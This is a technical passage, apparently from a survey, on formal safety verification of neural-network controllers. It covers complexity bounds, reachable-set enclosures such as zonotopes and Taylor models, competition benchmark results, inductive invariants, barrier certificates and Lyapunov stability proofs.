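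The hardness result holds even for a very simple plant that, in discrete time, adds the action to the state. The paper's formula f(x, u) = u gives the change in the state. If it gave the next state instead, there would be at most one possible state per leaf after the first step, and reachability would be easy to decide.

The problem can be PSPACE-complete only if k is written in binary, unless NP = PSPACE. If k were written in unary, the list of leaves that a run visits would be a certificate of polynomial length, so the problem would be in NP.

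When k is written in binary, such a list can be exponentially long, but an algorithm doesn't have to store it. After j steps, the state is the starting state plus a sum of j fixed actions, and this sum has few digits even for large j. The algorithm can guess one leaf at a time, update the sum, and keep only the tightest limits that the tree's comparisons have placed on the starting state. This method does not work for ReLU loops, because they can multiply the state at every step, and the result can need exponentially many digits.

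Schilling and colleagues don't use this memory-saving method in their tool, because they want the full set of reachable states. Their algorithm splits the current set of states along the tree's boundaries and follows each piece separately, so a tree with ℓ leaves can produce up to ℓᵏ pieces after k steps. *VESPA* (2026) uses similar splitting with boxes. Checking one box against the safe set takes constant time, so the running time depends largely on the number of boxes.

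### Networks that are easier to check

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) identifies two kinds of ReLU network for which the computation needed to check a single pass grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, provided that the number of inputs and outputs and the sets that define the question stay fixed.

One kind is the shallow network, which has a single hidden layer. Each of its n ReLUs switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary in the input space. With d inputs, n such boundaries divide the space into at most

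C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The network is linear on each region, so a few linear programs per region answer the question. With 100 ReLUs and two inputs, there are at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns. With ten inputs, the limit is about 1.9 × 10¹³, because the cost is still exponential in the number of inputs.

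The other kind is the two-level lattice network, which computes several linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minimums. For example, max(0, min(x, 1)) limits x to the range from 0 to 1. The output can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal. N linear functions have at most N(N − 1)/2 such boundaries, so the number of regions is again polynomial for a fixed number of inputs.

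Rewriting an ordinary deep network in one of these forms may not help. Some deep networks have exponentially many linear pieces with different slopes or offsets, and a lattice network has to store each of these linear functions separately. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that a lattice network can therefore be much larger than a deep network that computes the same function, even if it is easy to check relative to its size.

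The method can also check whether the state of a closed loop with a linear plant stays within a given polyhedron after one step. In every test on randomly generated lattice controllers with two inputs, some state left the polyhedron. This let the program stop early, so the running times are weak evidence of how long a proof of safety would take.

Each region can split again at every step, so the shallow network with 5,051 regions could produce up to 5,051¹⁰, or about 10³⁷, regions in ten steps. For a fixed number of steps k, this bound is polynomial in the number of neurons. If k is part of the input, the check has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, because a lattice network of polynomial size can compute the two-variable map from the subset-sum construction.

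### What the classes predict in practice

The complexity class is little help in predicting how long a particular check will take. Schilling and colleagues verified a decision tree that steers a quadrotor for 30 control periods. The tree has 177 nodes, 89 of them leaves, so in the worst case the set of reachable states could split into 89³⁰ pieces, or about 3 × 10⁵⁸. The check nevertheless took 84 seconds according to the paper's table, or 6.5 minutes according to its text. In their experience, the running time depends mainly on how often the set straddles one of the tree's boundaries.

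The tree imitates a neural network that other researchers had already verified on the same task. They had to split the initial set into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. The tree was much faster to check, even though bounded verification of trees is PSPACE-complete. However, the two results come from different tools that both over-approximate the reachable states, so this does not compare the two kinds of controller fairly.

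Running times can also vary widely within one class, as they did in the VerticalCAS experiments. Timing a few short horizons on the actual system and counting the ReLUs that the bounds leave undecided are therefore more useful than looking up the class.

The complexity classes are more useful for predicting which verdicts have short certificates and which questions have small encodings. For a bounded reachability question with k in unary, a "reachable" verdict always has a short certificate, but a "safe" verdict in general does not unless NP = coNP, so a solver's proof of safety can be extremely long. A question that alternates between "for all" and "there exists" has no general translation into a MILP of polynomial size unless NP = PSPACE. Where the application allows it, rewriting such a question as a plain safety property avoids this increase in size.

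The table lists the bounds for each version of the problem. Except where noted, the controller is a ReLU network, the plant is piecewise linear and the arithmetic is exact.

| Problem | How the input gives the horizon | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target from one rational start, piecewise-linear map | Unary | P-complete | Bazille and colleagues |
| Reach a target from some start | Unary | NP-complete | Akintunde and colleagues, 2018 |
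| The same for a continuous piecewise-linear map with two state variables | Unary | NP-complete | Bazille and colleagues |
| Every start reaches a goal, piecewise-linear map | Unary | coNP-complete | Bazille and colleagues |
| Safety in a branching environment | Unary | coNP-complete | Akintunde and colleagues, 2021 |
| Bounded CTL | Unary | PSPACE-hard, in coNEXPTIME | Akintunde and colleagues, 2021 |
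| Reach a target from some start | Binary | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME; NEXPTIME-complete if the sketch above is right | Arguments above |
| Decision-tree controller, plant that adds the action to the state | Binary | PSPACE-complete | Schilling and colleagues |
| Piecewise-linear map that rounds to multiples of 2⁻ⁿ | No limit on steps | PSPACE-complete | Bazille and colleagues |
| Shallow or two-level lattice network, fixed numbers of inputs and outputs | Single pass | Polynomial in the number of neurons | Ferlez and Shoukry |

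## Enclosing the reachable states when exact solving is too slow

An exact solver may have to search through a huge number of ReLU patterns. A verifier can avoid this search by computing an over-approximation, or enclosure, which is a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps others. It pushes the whole initial set through the controller and the plant, encloses the result in a simple shape such as a box, and starts the next step from that shape. This method is called set propagation.

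If the enclosure does not overlap the target set at any step up to k, the system is safe for k steps. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach the states in the overlap. The verifier then has to compute a tighter enclosure, find an actual run into the target, or return "unknown". Enclosures for k steps do not establish safety at later steps unless one of them fits inside an earlier one, a condition the next section uses.

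### Why plain intervals fail

The range-based verifier from the first section is the simplest form of set propagation. Its upper bound for the running example stays at 4 no matter how many steps follow, because it treats the state and the action as unrelated.

A better calculation keeps the link between the state and the action. Let r stand for ReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 4,

max(0, x − 1) ≤ r ≤ 0.75x

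The upper bound on r is the line 0.75x, which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph at (0, 0) and (4, 3). The next state, x − 0.5r, is therefore at least x − 0.375x = 0.625x, which is never negative, and at most x − 0.5(x − 1) = 0.5x + 0.5, which is never above 2.5. The resulting range, 0 to 2.5, is exact. For the next step, x lies between 0 and 2.5, so the upper line becomes 0.6x.

| Step | True range | Plain intervals | Linear bounds |
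|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 1 | 0 to 2.5 | −1.5 to 4 | 0 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 1.75 | −3 to 4 | 0 to 1.75 |
| 3 | 0 to 1.375 | −4.5 to 4 | 0 to 1.375 |

The linear bounds therefore prove, without any binary variables, that x cannot be 1.5 or more at step 3. At step 2 the enclosure overlaps the target x ≥ 1.5. The loop can reach the target at that step, but proving this requires a run such as the one starting at x = 4, because the overlap alone does not show it.

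CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on, computes linear bounds of this kind for whole networks. It works backwards from the output through the layers to bound the output in terms of the input.

### Zonotopes

With several state variables, boxes lose information even if the network is handled perfectly. Suppose a plant rotates the state (a, b) by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, and the initial set is the square with corners at (±1, ±1). After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. Each later step rotates the previous box and encloses the result in a new one, again √2 times as wide. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

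A zonotope can be rotated without adding error. It consists of a center and a list of vectors called generators. Each point in the set is the center plus a sum of the generators, each multiplied by its own number ζ between −1 and 1. Rotating the set only requires rotating the center and the generators. Multiplying the set by weights and adding biases is also exact.

ReLUs still need an approximation. The usual one encloses the ReLU's graph between two parallel lines and adds a new ζ for the gap between them. In the running example the initial set is x = 2 + 2ζ₁, and the narrowest pair of lines has slope 0.75:

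0.75x − 0.75 ≤ r ≤ 0.75x

r = 1.125 + 1.5ζ₁ + 0.375ζ₂

next x = 1.4375 + 1.25ζ₁ − 0.1875ζ₂

The next state therefore lies between 0 and 2.875, a slightly looser range than the true one. Lines with slope 1 fit the neuron less tightly but give exactly 0 to 2.5 here, so the tightest fit around a single neuron does not always give the tightest bounds on the next state.

### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

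Many verification tools handle plants whose state follows a differential equation. The controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds its action constant in between, so the enclosure must also cover the states between readings.

Taylor models are a common choice for such plants. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the polynomial's error. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe how a tool can find a valid remainder. For a small example, take a state that decays at a rate equal to its own value and starts at some x₀ between 0 and 1:

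1. Choose a polynomial that approximates the motion, here x₀(1 − t).
2. Guess a remainder, say −0.01 to 0.01.
3. Insert the polynomial plus the remainder into the equation x(t) = x₀ − ∫x(s)ds, where the integral runs from 0 to t.
4. If the result is the same polynomial plus an interval inside the guess, the remainder is valid. Otherwise, enlarge the guess and try again.

For times up to 0.1, the third step gives x₀(1 − t) plus an interval from −0.001 to 0.006, so the guess is valid. For times up to 1, no remainder passes this test, however large, so the tool has to take shorter steps. Shorter steps give tighter enclosures, but the tool has to compute more of them.

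Polynomial zonotopes extend zonotopes by allowing powers and products of the ζs. For example, the points (ζ, ζ²) form a piece of a parabola, which a polynomial zonotope represents exactly and an ordinary zonotope can only enclose. The tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant.

### Where the controller analysis meets the plant analysis

A verifier can alternate between good existing tools for neural networks and for differential equations, but the two kinds of tool usually represent sets differently, and each conversion can lose the links between variables. In the running example, suppose the verifier converts the zonotope above into a plain range of actions, −1.5 to 0.375, before passing it to the plant. Adding this range to states between 0 and 4 gives −1.5 to 4.375, which is a worse bound than plain intervals give.

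Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, reduce this loss when Taylor models enclose the plant and zonotopes enclose the network's output. To convert a Taylor model to a zonotope, they keep the linear part exactly and put only the rest into an interval. One coordinate of their example is

1.7 − 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.6a²

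where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The last term lies between 0 and 0.6, so the coordinate becomes 2 − 0.5a + 0.4b, plus or minus 0.3. The zonotope no longer records that the last term depends on a, but it keeps everything else. Converting back loses nothing, because the 0.3 becomes the new remainder.

They also keep the Taylor model of the state from one control period to the next and replace only the part that describes the action, which preserves the dependencies among the state variables. As the algorithm is written, the action gets its own variables, so its dependence on the state seems to be lost.

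Their tool, JuliaReach, was the first to solve every problem in the 2021 edition of an annual competition. On one problem, in which a unicycle has to reach a goal after 50 control periods, JuliaReach took 93 seconds. Sherlock, which replaces the network with a polynomial and so avoids the conversion, took 525 seconds, partly because it had to repeat its analysis for each of the controller's two outputs. NNV ran out of memory. It uses CORA's zonotopes for the plant and star sets for the network. Star sets are like zonotopes, except that the ζs must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Schilling and colleagues attribute NNV's loss of precision to switching between the two kinds of set.

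### Turning a network into a differential equation

Verisig, a tool that Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues published in 2019, removes the boundary between controller and plant by writing the network itself as a differential equation. It works for networks whose activation function is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The sigmoid's derivative is σ(1 − σ), so a quantity g that starts at 1/2 and changes at the rate

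g′ = z · g · (1 − g)

equals σ(z) after one unit of time. For z = 2, for example, g rises from 0.5 to 0.88, which is σ(2).

Verisig gives each layer of the network its own period of this artificial time. The result is a hybrid automaton, a system that switches between several sets of differential equations. Flow*, a tool based on Taylor models, can then analyze the controller and plant together and keep track of how they depend on each other. However, the automaton needs more variables for networks with more neurons, and the method does not work for ReLUs, whose slope changes abruptly at zero.

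### Splitting the initial set

Smaller sets produce less error, so a verifier can cut the initial set into pieces, analyze each one separately and combine the results. With plain intervals, cutting [0, 4] into four equal pieces lowers the running example's upper bound after one step from 4 to 3, and cutting it into eight lowers the bound to 2.75. The verifier can process the pieces in parallel.

The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Splitting each of 12 variables into four gives almost 17 million pieces, so tools usually split only the variables that matter most.

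### One step at a time or all steps at once

The methods so far enclose the reachable states after each step and compute the next step from that enclosure. A one-shot analysis instead treats all k steps as a single computation and bounds the final state in terms of the initial state. In the turning square example, it multiplies the eight rotations together, which gives the identity, so it returns the original square even though it uses only boxes for its input and output.

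One-shot bounds, which cover all the steps jointly, are tighter than step-by-step bounds because no error enters between steps, but they take longer to compute. Shen and Chou compared the two over ten steps of a randomly initialised network that stood in for a plant. The one-shot enclosures were slightly tighter, but their step-by-step program was about 100 times faster. Some of the speed difference may come from the implementation rather than the method.

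The one-shot computation can take many minutes for longer horizons. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) used it for 100 steps of a quadcopter with 12 state variables in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. The controller had only two hidden layers of eight neurons each, but the computation took 36 minutes on a desktop computer with a graphics card, with the initial set split into four pieces.

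### Results from the 2026 competition

The annual ARCH-COMP competition provides the most direct comparison of current tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural-network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems on the same server. The four include CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, and immrax, which is discussed below.

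The table gives the time in seconds for each successful proof. Some problems require the loop to reach a goal rather than avoid a set. An enclosure that lies entirely inside the goal proves that the loop reaches it.

| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
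| Cart on a spring, sigmoid controller | 4 | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | Unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | Not verified |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
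| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | Smaller initial set only | Unknown | No result |

Using an enclosure can save a lot of time on the unicycle problem. OvertPoly, which encodes the controller exactly, took 66 minutes on a similar problem, although the two experiments may differ in hardware and in how they model the plant.

Two more systems were unsafe: an airplane with 12 state variables and the double pendulum with a different controller. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation in both systems in under seven seconds. An enclosure that touches the unsafe set does not prove a violation, so the tools searched for a single unsafe run instead. CORA and JuliaReach then enclosed that run to rule out rounding errors in the simulation as the cause.

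The number of state variables does not predict which problems are hard. CORA verified the quadrotor, which has 12, in 33 seconds, but nobody verified the full docking or cart-pole problems, which have four each. Sasaki and colleagues suggest the cart-pole is hard because its controller acts 50 times a second, so small errors accumulate over 500 steps. CORA's proof for the cart-pole covers an initial set 40% as wide as the original in each of the four variables, or about 2.6% of its volume.

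For the docking problem, they blame the safety condition, which limits the spacecraft's speed based on its distance from the target. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's enclosure also grew out of control while the simulated runs stayed stable. JuliaReach could verify the problem only after halving the range of initial speeds.

Splitting the initial set accounts for some of the longest running times. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach did not split it and could prove the property only for an initial set 1% as wide in each of six variables.

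The problems also included the aircraft advisory system from the section on exact solving. The tools fixed one rule for choosing the pilot's acceleration instead of covering every acceleration the pilot might choose. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, all three tools verified the system for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration. CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation for a pilot who always picks the worst one, consistent with the violation that VenMAS had found. The verification is correct for the system that the tools checked, but it does not show that the aircraft keep their distance when the pilot chooses other accelerations.

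Immrax changes the loop in another way, by assuming that the controller acts continuously rather than at fixed intervals. It was very fast, taking 0.12 seconds on cruise control. But on the single pendulum it found a violation where the other three tools proved there was none, because the same network behaves differently when it acts continuously. For attitude control, the competition report's table lists immrax's result as a violation, but its text describes it as a proof.

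Year-to-year progress is now mainly in speed. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) described speed-ups of up to a factor of ten, with NNV and JuliaReach as examples. In 2026, NNV did not take part, and the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model code. None of the controllers had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

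### Training controllers that are easy to enclose

The two navigation controllers in the table are the same size and perform the same task. CORA took 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard one, but only 2.3 seconds for the robust one, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Retraining a controller can therefore take less work than improving the verifier.

Shen and Chou built DiffReach, a tool that computes enclosures of the reachable states on a graphics card. It can also compute how slight changes to the network's weights would change an enclosure's size, so training can reduce that size along with the controller's ordinary errors. In their tests on a quadrotor and on pushing a T-shaped object, training this way made the enclosures much tighter and the controllers only slightly less accurate.

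DiffReach gains much of its speed by using only very simple Taylor models, most of them linear. CROWN's bounds for the network are also linear, so DiffReach can keep track of how the action depends on the state when it converts between the two. According to Shen and Chou, earlier combinations of Taylor models and CROWN passed plain intervals instead.

Their largest test was a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. Enclosing 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, took 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position variables, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as the set covered by 100,000 simulated runs. The true reachable set is at least as wide as the simulated one, so the enclosure is on average at most 1.37 times as wide as the true set.

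The results were weaker for other systems and longer horizons. For the hand of a robot arm with ten joints, the enclosure was about twice as wide as the simulated set in one direction, and splitting into 512 pieces reduced this to about 1.4 times. When Shen and Chou made the horizon for the quadrotor's controller five times longer, 42% of the enclosures grew to infinite size. Splitting lowered that share to 24%.

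### Verifying a small controller in place of a large planner

Some robots plan their paths with generative models, such as diffusion models, which turn random noise into a plan step by step. These models often have millions of parameters, far too many for current verifiers. Larger networks also make the enclosures looser. Nath and colleagues found that a larger controller followed its path more accurately, which shrank the true reachable set, but the computed enclosure grew. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the enclosure grew without limit even though the actual runs stayed close together.

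Their solution is to verify only a small network that steers the robot along a plan:

1. Sample a plan from the generative model and treat it as fixed.
2. Enclose all the states that the robot can be in while the small controller follows this plan, for every permitted starting state and disturbance.
3. If the enclosure avoids all obstacles and ends inside the goal, add the plan to a library. Otherwise, discard it.
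4. When the robot runs, sample a new plan, but follow the plan in the library that is closest to it.

The large model therefore never controls the robot directly, and its errors cannot cause a collision as long as the plant model and the disturbance bounds are correct. The library needs enough plans to include one close to what the large model would have done. Nath and colleagues prove a bound for this, assuming that the plant has no disturbances and that plans near the new one can also be followed safely. If each sampled plan has a 10% chance of being close enough, 30 samples include a suitable one with at least 95% probability.

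In tests on a simulated quadcopter moving in a vertical plane around an obstacle, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion model were safe when carried out without feedback, and 94.4% were safe when the small controller followed them. With plans from a vision-language model for a wheeled robot, only 16% of 50 trials were safe, even with the controller. The method discards any plan it cannot verify, so every plan in the library is safe.

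Another of their experiments shows why simulation is a poor substitute. The quadcopter hit the obstacle in seven of a million simulated flights along one path. The enclosure for that path overlapped the obstacle, so the method would have rejected the path without simulating any flights. Nath and colleagues present the overlap as immediate proof that a collision is possible, but the overlap alone does not prove that, because the enclosure also contains states that the quadcopter cannot reach. For the paths that the method accepts, the guarantee covers 100 steps, or five seconds of flight.

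## Proving that an unsafe state is never reached

To prove safety over an unbounded horizon, a verifier has to find an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe state. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state and, for every state in the set, also contains the next state. Every run therefore starts in the set and stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

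Checking an inductive invariant requires analyzing only one step of the loop, and so only one copy of the network, even though the proof covers infinitely many steps. In the running example, the loop maps [0, 4] to [0, 2.5], which lies inside [0, 4], so [0, 4] is an inductive invariant and x never exceeds 4.

The earlier argument that the growing machine never halts also uses an inductive invariant, the set of all states in which the line is 0 or 1 and counter 1 is zero. This invariant doesn't limit counter 0, so it holds even though counter 0 grows forever.

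The condition on counter 1 is necessary because without it the set would contain the state (1, 5, 3), from which the machine goes straight to the STOP line. The machine never reaches that state, but the check would still fail because it covers every state in the set, including unreachable ones. For this reason, a true safety claim is often not inductive by itself, and most of the work is finding a smaller set that is inductive.

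### Adding states until no new ones appear

In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues proposed a procedure that computes the states the loop can reach within n steps, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It stops when step n + 1 adds no new states, and n is then called a fixed point. The loop can reach a target only if it can do so within those n steps, so checking n steps is enough to show whether the target is ever reached.

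The cycling machine returns to its starting state after three steps, so the procedure stops there. In the running example with initial states in [0, 4], the procedure stops after one step, because the second step leads to [0, 1.75], which lies inside [0, 2.5].

But if the only starting state is 4, the state after k steps is 1 + 3/2ᵏ, so every step adds a new state. The procedure can stop only when it has found the exact set of reachable states, so here it never stops, even though the initial set is smaller than before. The interval [0, 4] is still an inductive invariant that contains the starting state.

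Hosseini and Lomuscio instead test the largest possible candidate, the set of all safe states, by checking whether the loop maps it into itself. This single check proves that x never exceeds 4, but it fails for the growing machine because the loop maps the safe state (1, 5, 3) to an unsafe one.

In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their algorithm adds reachable states as before, but it also applies the loop repeatedly to the whole state space. Suppose the running example's state space is [0, 10], the start is 4 and the unsafe set is x ≥ 5. From anywhere in [0, 10], the state is at most 5.5 after one step and at most 3.25 after two. No run can therefore be unsafe from step 2 onwards, and at steps 0 and 1 the run from 4 is at 4 and 2.5. This proves safety in a case where the fixed-point procedure runs forever. (The algorithm as printed checks the reachable states only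 from step 1, so the initial states need a separate check.)

### Choosing which quantities to bound

An over-approximation can stop growing even if the exact set of reachable states does not. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses polyhedra whose sides face a list of directions, called a template, that the user chooses in advance. For each direction, a MILP computes how far the next states can extend, and these limits define the next polyhedron. The procedure reports "safe" once the newest polyhedra lie inside the earlier ones and no polyhedron touches the unsafe set.

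The cruise-control example shows how much the choice of template matters. One car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and at each step a network chooses whether the following car accelerates or brakes. The cars start 20 to 40 metres apart.

- Rectangles bound each car's position separately. If the front car is 100 to 120 metres along the road and the other is 20 to 40 metres behind, the rear car is somewhere between 60 and 100 metres. The rectangle then includes the case of both cars at 100 metres, which is a false crash.
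- Octagons also bound the difference between two positions, so they keep track of the distance and avoid the false crash. But they bound the positions too, and these increase forever, so no new octagon fits inside the earlier ones.
- A custom template bounds the distance and ignores the absolute positions. With this template, the procedure finds a safe invariant.

Ignoring the positions has the same effect as putting no limit on counter 0 in the growing machine, and in both cases someone has to know which quantities matter.

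Bacci and colleagues verified controllers with two hidden layers of up to 64 neurons for cruise control, a bouncing ball and a cart-pole. One template per problem was enough for several controllers. A method based on the range of the network's outputs failed in every case.

### Checking a candidate when the network is large

Even a single step can be too hard to check if the network is large. SMT solvers, which are general-purpose solvers for logical and arithmetic constraints, can handle complicated plants but not large networks, and network verifiers usually can't handle the plant. Zhou and Tripakis (2023) combine the two in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They split the candidate invariant into pieces. For each piece, a network verifier bounds the controller's actions, and an SMT solver then checks whether the plant can leave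 the invariant under any action within those bounds. If the check fails, the algorithm splits the piece further.

For the candidate [0, 4] in the running example, halving the pieces gives the following:

| Piece | Actions | Next state | Inside [0, 4]? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −1.5 to 0 | −1.5 to 4 | No, so split |
| 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 2 | No, so split |
| 2 to 4 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | Yes |
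| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 to 2 | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 to 2 | Yes |

Three pieces are enough to prove that [0, 4] is an inductive invariant. The algorithm can also prove that a candidate set is not an inductive invariant, by finding a piece from which every state leaves the set. If the state space is infinite, the algorithm may keep splitting pieces forever, although it always finished in the experiments.

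It took seconds for networks of up to 2 × 1,024 neurons. Checking the network and the plant together in one formula timed out after an hour for every network larger than 2 × 56 neurons. These times exclude finding the candidate, which the user must supply.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) separates the network from the plant, much as the highway proof in the third section does. An induction proof shows that the loop stays safe as long as the controller's actions satisfy a formula. A sound verifier for single networks then only has to check the network against that formula.

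### Using several steps at once

k-induction can prove some claims that are true but not inductive. It has two parts:

1. The claim holds in the first k states of every run.
2. Whenever the claim holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

For k = 1, this is ordinary induction. For the growing machine, one possible claim is that the line is 0 or 1, with no condition on counter 1. With k = 2, this claim fails part 2 because the states (0, 4, 3) and (1, 5, 3) satisfy it but lead to the STOP line.

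The proof works with k = 3. Any three consecutive states on lines 0 and 1 include a jump from line 1 back to line 0, which happens only if counter 1 is zero. No instruction changes counter 1, so the next state is also on line 0 or 1. The proof doesn't require anyone to notice that counter 1 matters, but each check needs three copies of the loop instead of one. Larger values of k need more copies, and some true claims can't be proved with any k.

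### Barrier certificates

One can also describe an invariant by a function. A barrier certificate is a function B from states to numbers that satisfies three conditions, where f(x) is the state after x:

B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x

B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state x

B starts at or below zero and never increases along a run, so no run can reach an unsafe state, where B is positive. The states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant. In the running example, B(x) = x − 4 proves that x never exceeds 4.

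The third condition is stricter than necessary, since requiring B(f(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0 would be enough. But B is easier to search for under the stricter condition, because the average of two functions that satisfy that condition also satisfies it.

With random noise, a barrier certificate can bound the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) combines this with k-induction for controllers with noisy sensor readings. Here B is never negative and is at least 1 on the unsafe set. Its expected value may rise by up to c in one step, but it must not rise over k steps. The probability of staying safe forever from the state s₀ is then at least

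1 − k·B(s₀) − k(k − 1)c/2

For k = 1, the system stays safe forever with a probability of at least 1 − B(s₀). By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with one cent, plays only fair games and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever having a dollar. With k = 2, B(s₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.02, the probability of staying safe forever is at least 96%.

### Training a certificate and checking it

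For plants and controllers described by polynomials, an optimisation program can search for a polynomial B directly. More complicated systems may need a more flexible function, so many researchers train a second neural network to serve as B. Training uses only a finite sample of states, so the result needs a proof before anyone can rely on it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual cycle, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

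1. A learner trains a candidate that satisfies the conditions on the sampled states.
2. A verifier checks the conditions on all states.
3. If a condition fails somewhere, the verifier returns a state where it fails, the learner adds this state to the sample, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the running example starts in [0, 4], the unsafe set is x ≥ 5, and the learner uses functions of the form B(x) = x − b. It samples the initial states 0 and 1 and the unsafe state 6, then sets b to 3.5, halfway between 1 and 6.

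| Candidate | Counterexample | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x − 3.5 | 4 | Initial state with B = 0.5, above zero |
| x − 5 | 5 | Unsafe state with B = 0, not above zero |
| x − 4.5 | None | Proof complete |

A real certificate has many more parameters, and the cycle may never end. FOSSIL is one tool that implements this cycle. Some versions also shrink the trained network to make it easier to verify, according to *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026).

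For a continuous-time plant, the third condition usually constrains the derivative of B along the motion. If B is a ReLU network, it has kinks where this derivative does not exist. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) therefore uses a different condition, which also covers networks with other piecewise-linear activation functions.

### Lyapunov functions and stability

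Engineers often want a controller to bring the system to rest at a particular state, usually labelled 0. A system is globally asymptotically stable if every run converges to 0 and runs that start close enough to 0 stay close to it. The running example does not have this property, since any run that starts at or below 1 stays where it started.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability in much the same way as a barrier certificate proves safety. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses these conditions:

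V(x) ≥ 0

V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ −‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the distance from x to 0. V falls by at least ‖x‖² at every step but never goes below zero. The squared distances along a run therefore add up to at most V(x₀), so they must shrink to zero. If V is also continuous, this proves global asymptotic stability for a ReLU controller.

For example, take a loop that halves positive states and multiplies negative ones by 0.75. V(x) = 3x² falls by 2.25x² for positive states and by about 1.31x² for negative ones, so the loop is stable. V also proves safety, because a run that starts between −2 and 2 has V ≤ 12 from then on and so never leaves that interval.

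Korda looks for V among polynomials. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0, so polynomial constraints describe the network exactly. Korda then tries to write the required inequalities in terms of sums of squares, which can't be negative. For a fixed degree, this is a convex optimisation problem.

Some solving times for linear plants with ReLU controllers were:

| State variables | Network | Time |
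|---|---|---|
| 10 | One hidden layer, 100 neurons | 1.2 s |
| 10 | One hidden layer, 500 neurons | 59 s |
| 30 | One hidden layer, 200 neurons | 59 s |
| 50 | One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 46 s |
| 50 | One hidden layer, 100 neurons | Set-up took over two hours |
| 10 | 30 layers of 20 neurons | 16 s |

The method certified every stable system that Korda generated and none of the unstable ones. However, he generated the stable systems using a random procedure that guarantees stability, so this success rate may not hold for trained controllers.

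No method can have this success rate on all systems. Korda proves that global asymptotic stability is undecidable even for a linear plant with a ReLU controller. The proof starts from a 2001 result by Vincent Blondel and colleagues about systems that multiply the state by a fixed matrix and then clip every entry to between −1 and 1. No algorithm can decide whether such a system is stable. Two ReLUs can do the clipping:

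clip(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

A ReLU controller can therefore compute the next state, and the plant copies it. So no algorithm can compute, for every system, a polynomial degree at which the search is certain to succeed if the system is stable. Otherwise, running the search at that degree would decide stability.

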